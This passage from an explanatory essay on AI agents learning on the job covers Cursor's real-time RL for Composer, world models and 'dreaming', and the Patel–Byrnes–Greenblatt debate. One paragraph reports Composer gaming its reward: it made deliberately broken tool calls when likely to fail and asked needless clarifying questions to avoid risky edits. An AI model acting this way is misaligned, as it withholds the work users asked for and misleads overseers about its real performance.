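Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

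Composer also found ways to cheat. Training at first ignored attempts with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems, but a model that learns from a single manager could develop similar habits with nobody monitoring it.

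Cursor's method is a form of learning after release, but it is far from learning a job. Each update uses billions of tokens from many users and teaches every copy of the model the same thing. The employee who takes in 50,000 tokens a day would need 80 working years to take in one billion. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to what the biologist needs.

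### Practice in a simulation of the job

Patel also proposes that a model make up for scarce experience by "dreaming", or practicing in a simulation it builds. His precedent is EfficientZero, which could do this because it had learned to predict what would follow each move in an Atari game.

Researchers call such a predictor a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes it from a policy, which chooses the agent's next action. Some world models predict what the agent will see, such as the next frames of a video, while others predict a compressed description of the situation. An agent can use either kind to plan ahead or to generate practice. Zhu adds that language models may already contain a rough world model, because the text they train on describes many actions and their consequences.

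Small errors build up in a long simulation. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 10-step simulation is entirely right about 90% of the time, but a 200-step simulation only about 13% of the time. The real game quickly exposes EfficientZero's wrong predictions, but an agent that simulates a sales negotiation may not find out for months that it misjudged the customer.

Patel imagines a command that makes a model write RL environments for the skills one user needs and then train on them. This would be a targeted fix that the model makes itself, for a single customer. It would save the engineer's week of work, but not the cost of practice. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per training task, 2,000 tasks for the biologist would cost $4.8 million. For this to make sense for a single lab, the model would have to need far less practice, or computing would have to become far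 cheaper.

### Is today's training a step or a detour?

Patel now sees RLVR as a way to produce an agent competent enough to start getting real experience, one that can orient itself in an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks. In his sketch of how this might work at the end of 2027, an agent works with someone for a week and receives a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, perhaps by self-distillation or dreaming. Each round would make the model better at work close to what it could already do, so its skills would spread beyond what a lab could grade.

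Byrnes thinks that neither RLVR nor imitation can teach a model with frozen weights to learn continually. On that view, more practice tasks may produce a very useful system but bring developers no closer to one that learns as people do. He accepts that self-distillation would count as real continual learning, because it changes the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to invent and absorb new concepts. Patel's agents would not be a closed group, since they would learn from real work.

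Byrnes's thought experiment is a bigger difficulty for Patel. Self-distillation can pass on only what the teacher copy of the model has understood during the session, so if the model can't learn linear algebra in context, the teacher has nothing useful to pass on. One reader suggested working in stages, where the model learns as much as it can in context, trains that into its weights, and starts the next session from there. It might learn about matrices in one round and eigenvectors in the next. Byrnes left open whether this could work.

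Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, thinks that reinforcement learning could come to resemble the way people learn at work. In his reply to Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he guesses that people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, and they learn less from each adjustment. He considers both differences a matter of degree, and both were shrinking. If he is right, RLVR leads towards learning on the job even if no single practice task teaches it.

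In his 2026 essay, Patel therefore withdraws half of his 2025 dilemma. He had argued that building skills into models beforehand was pointless if they were soon going to learn on the job. He now argues that those skills make an agent good enough to be given a job to learn from. He keeps the other half, since he still doubts that built-in skills and long contexts can replace lasting learning. On this view, fixes have to produce an agent that employers will tolerate while it learns, rather than cover all the world's work. Patel doesn't estimate how many fixes that would take.
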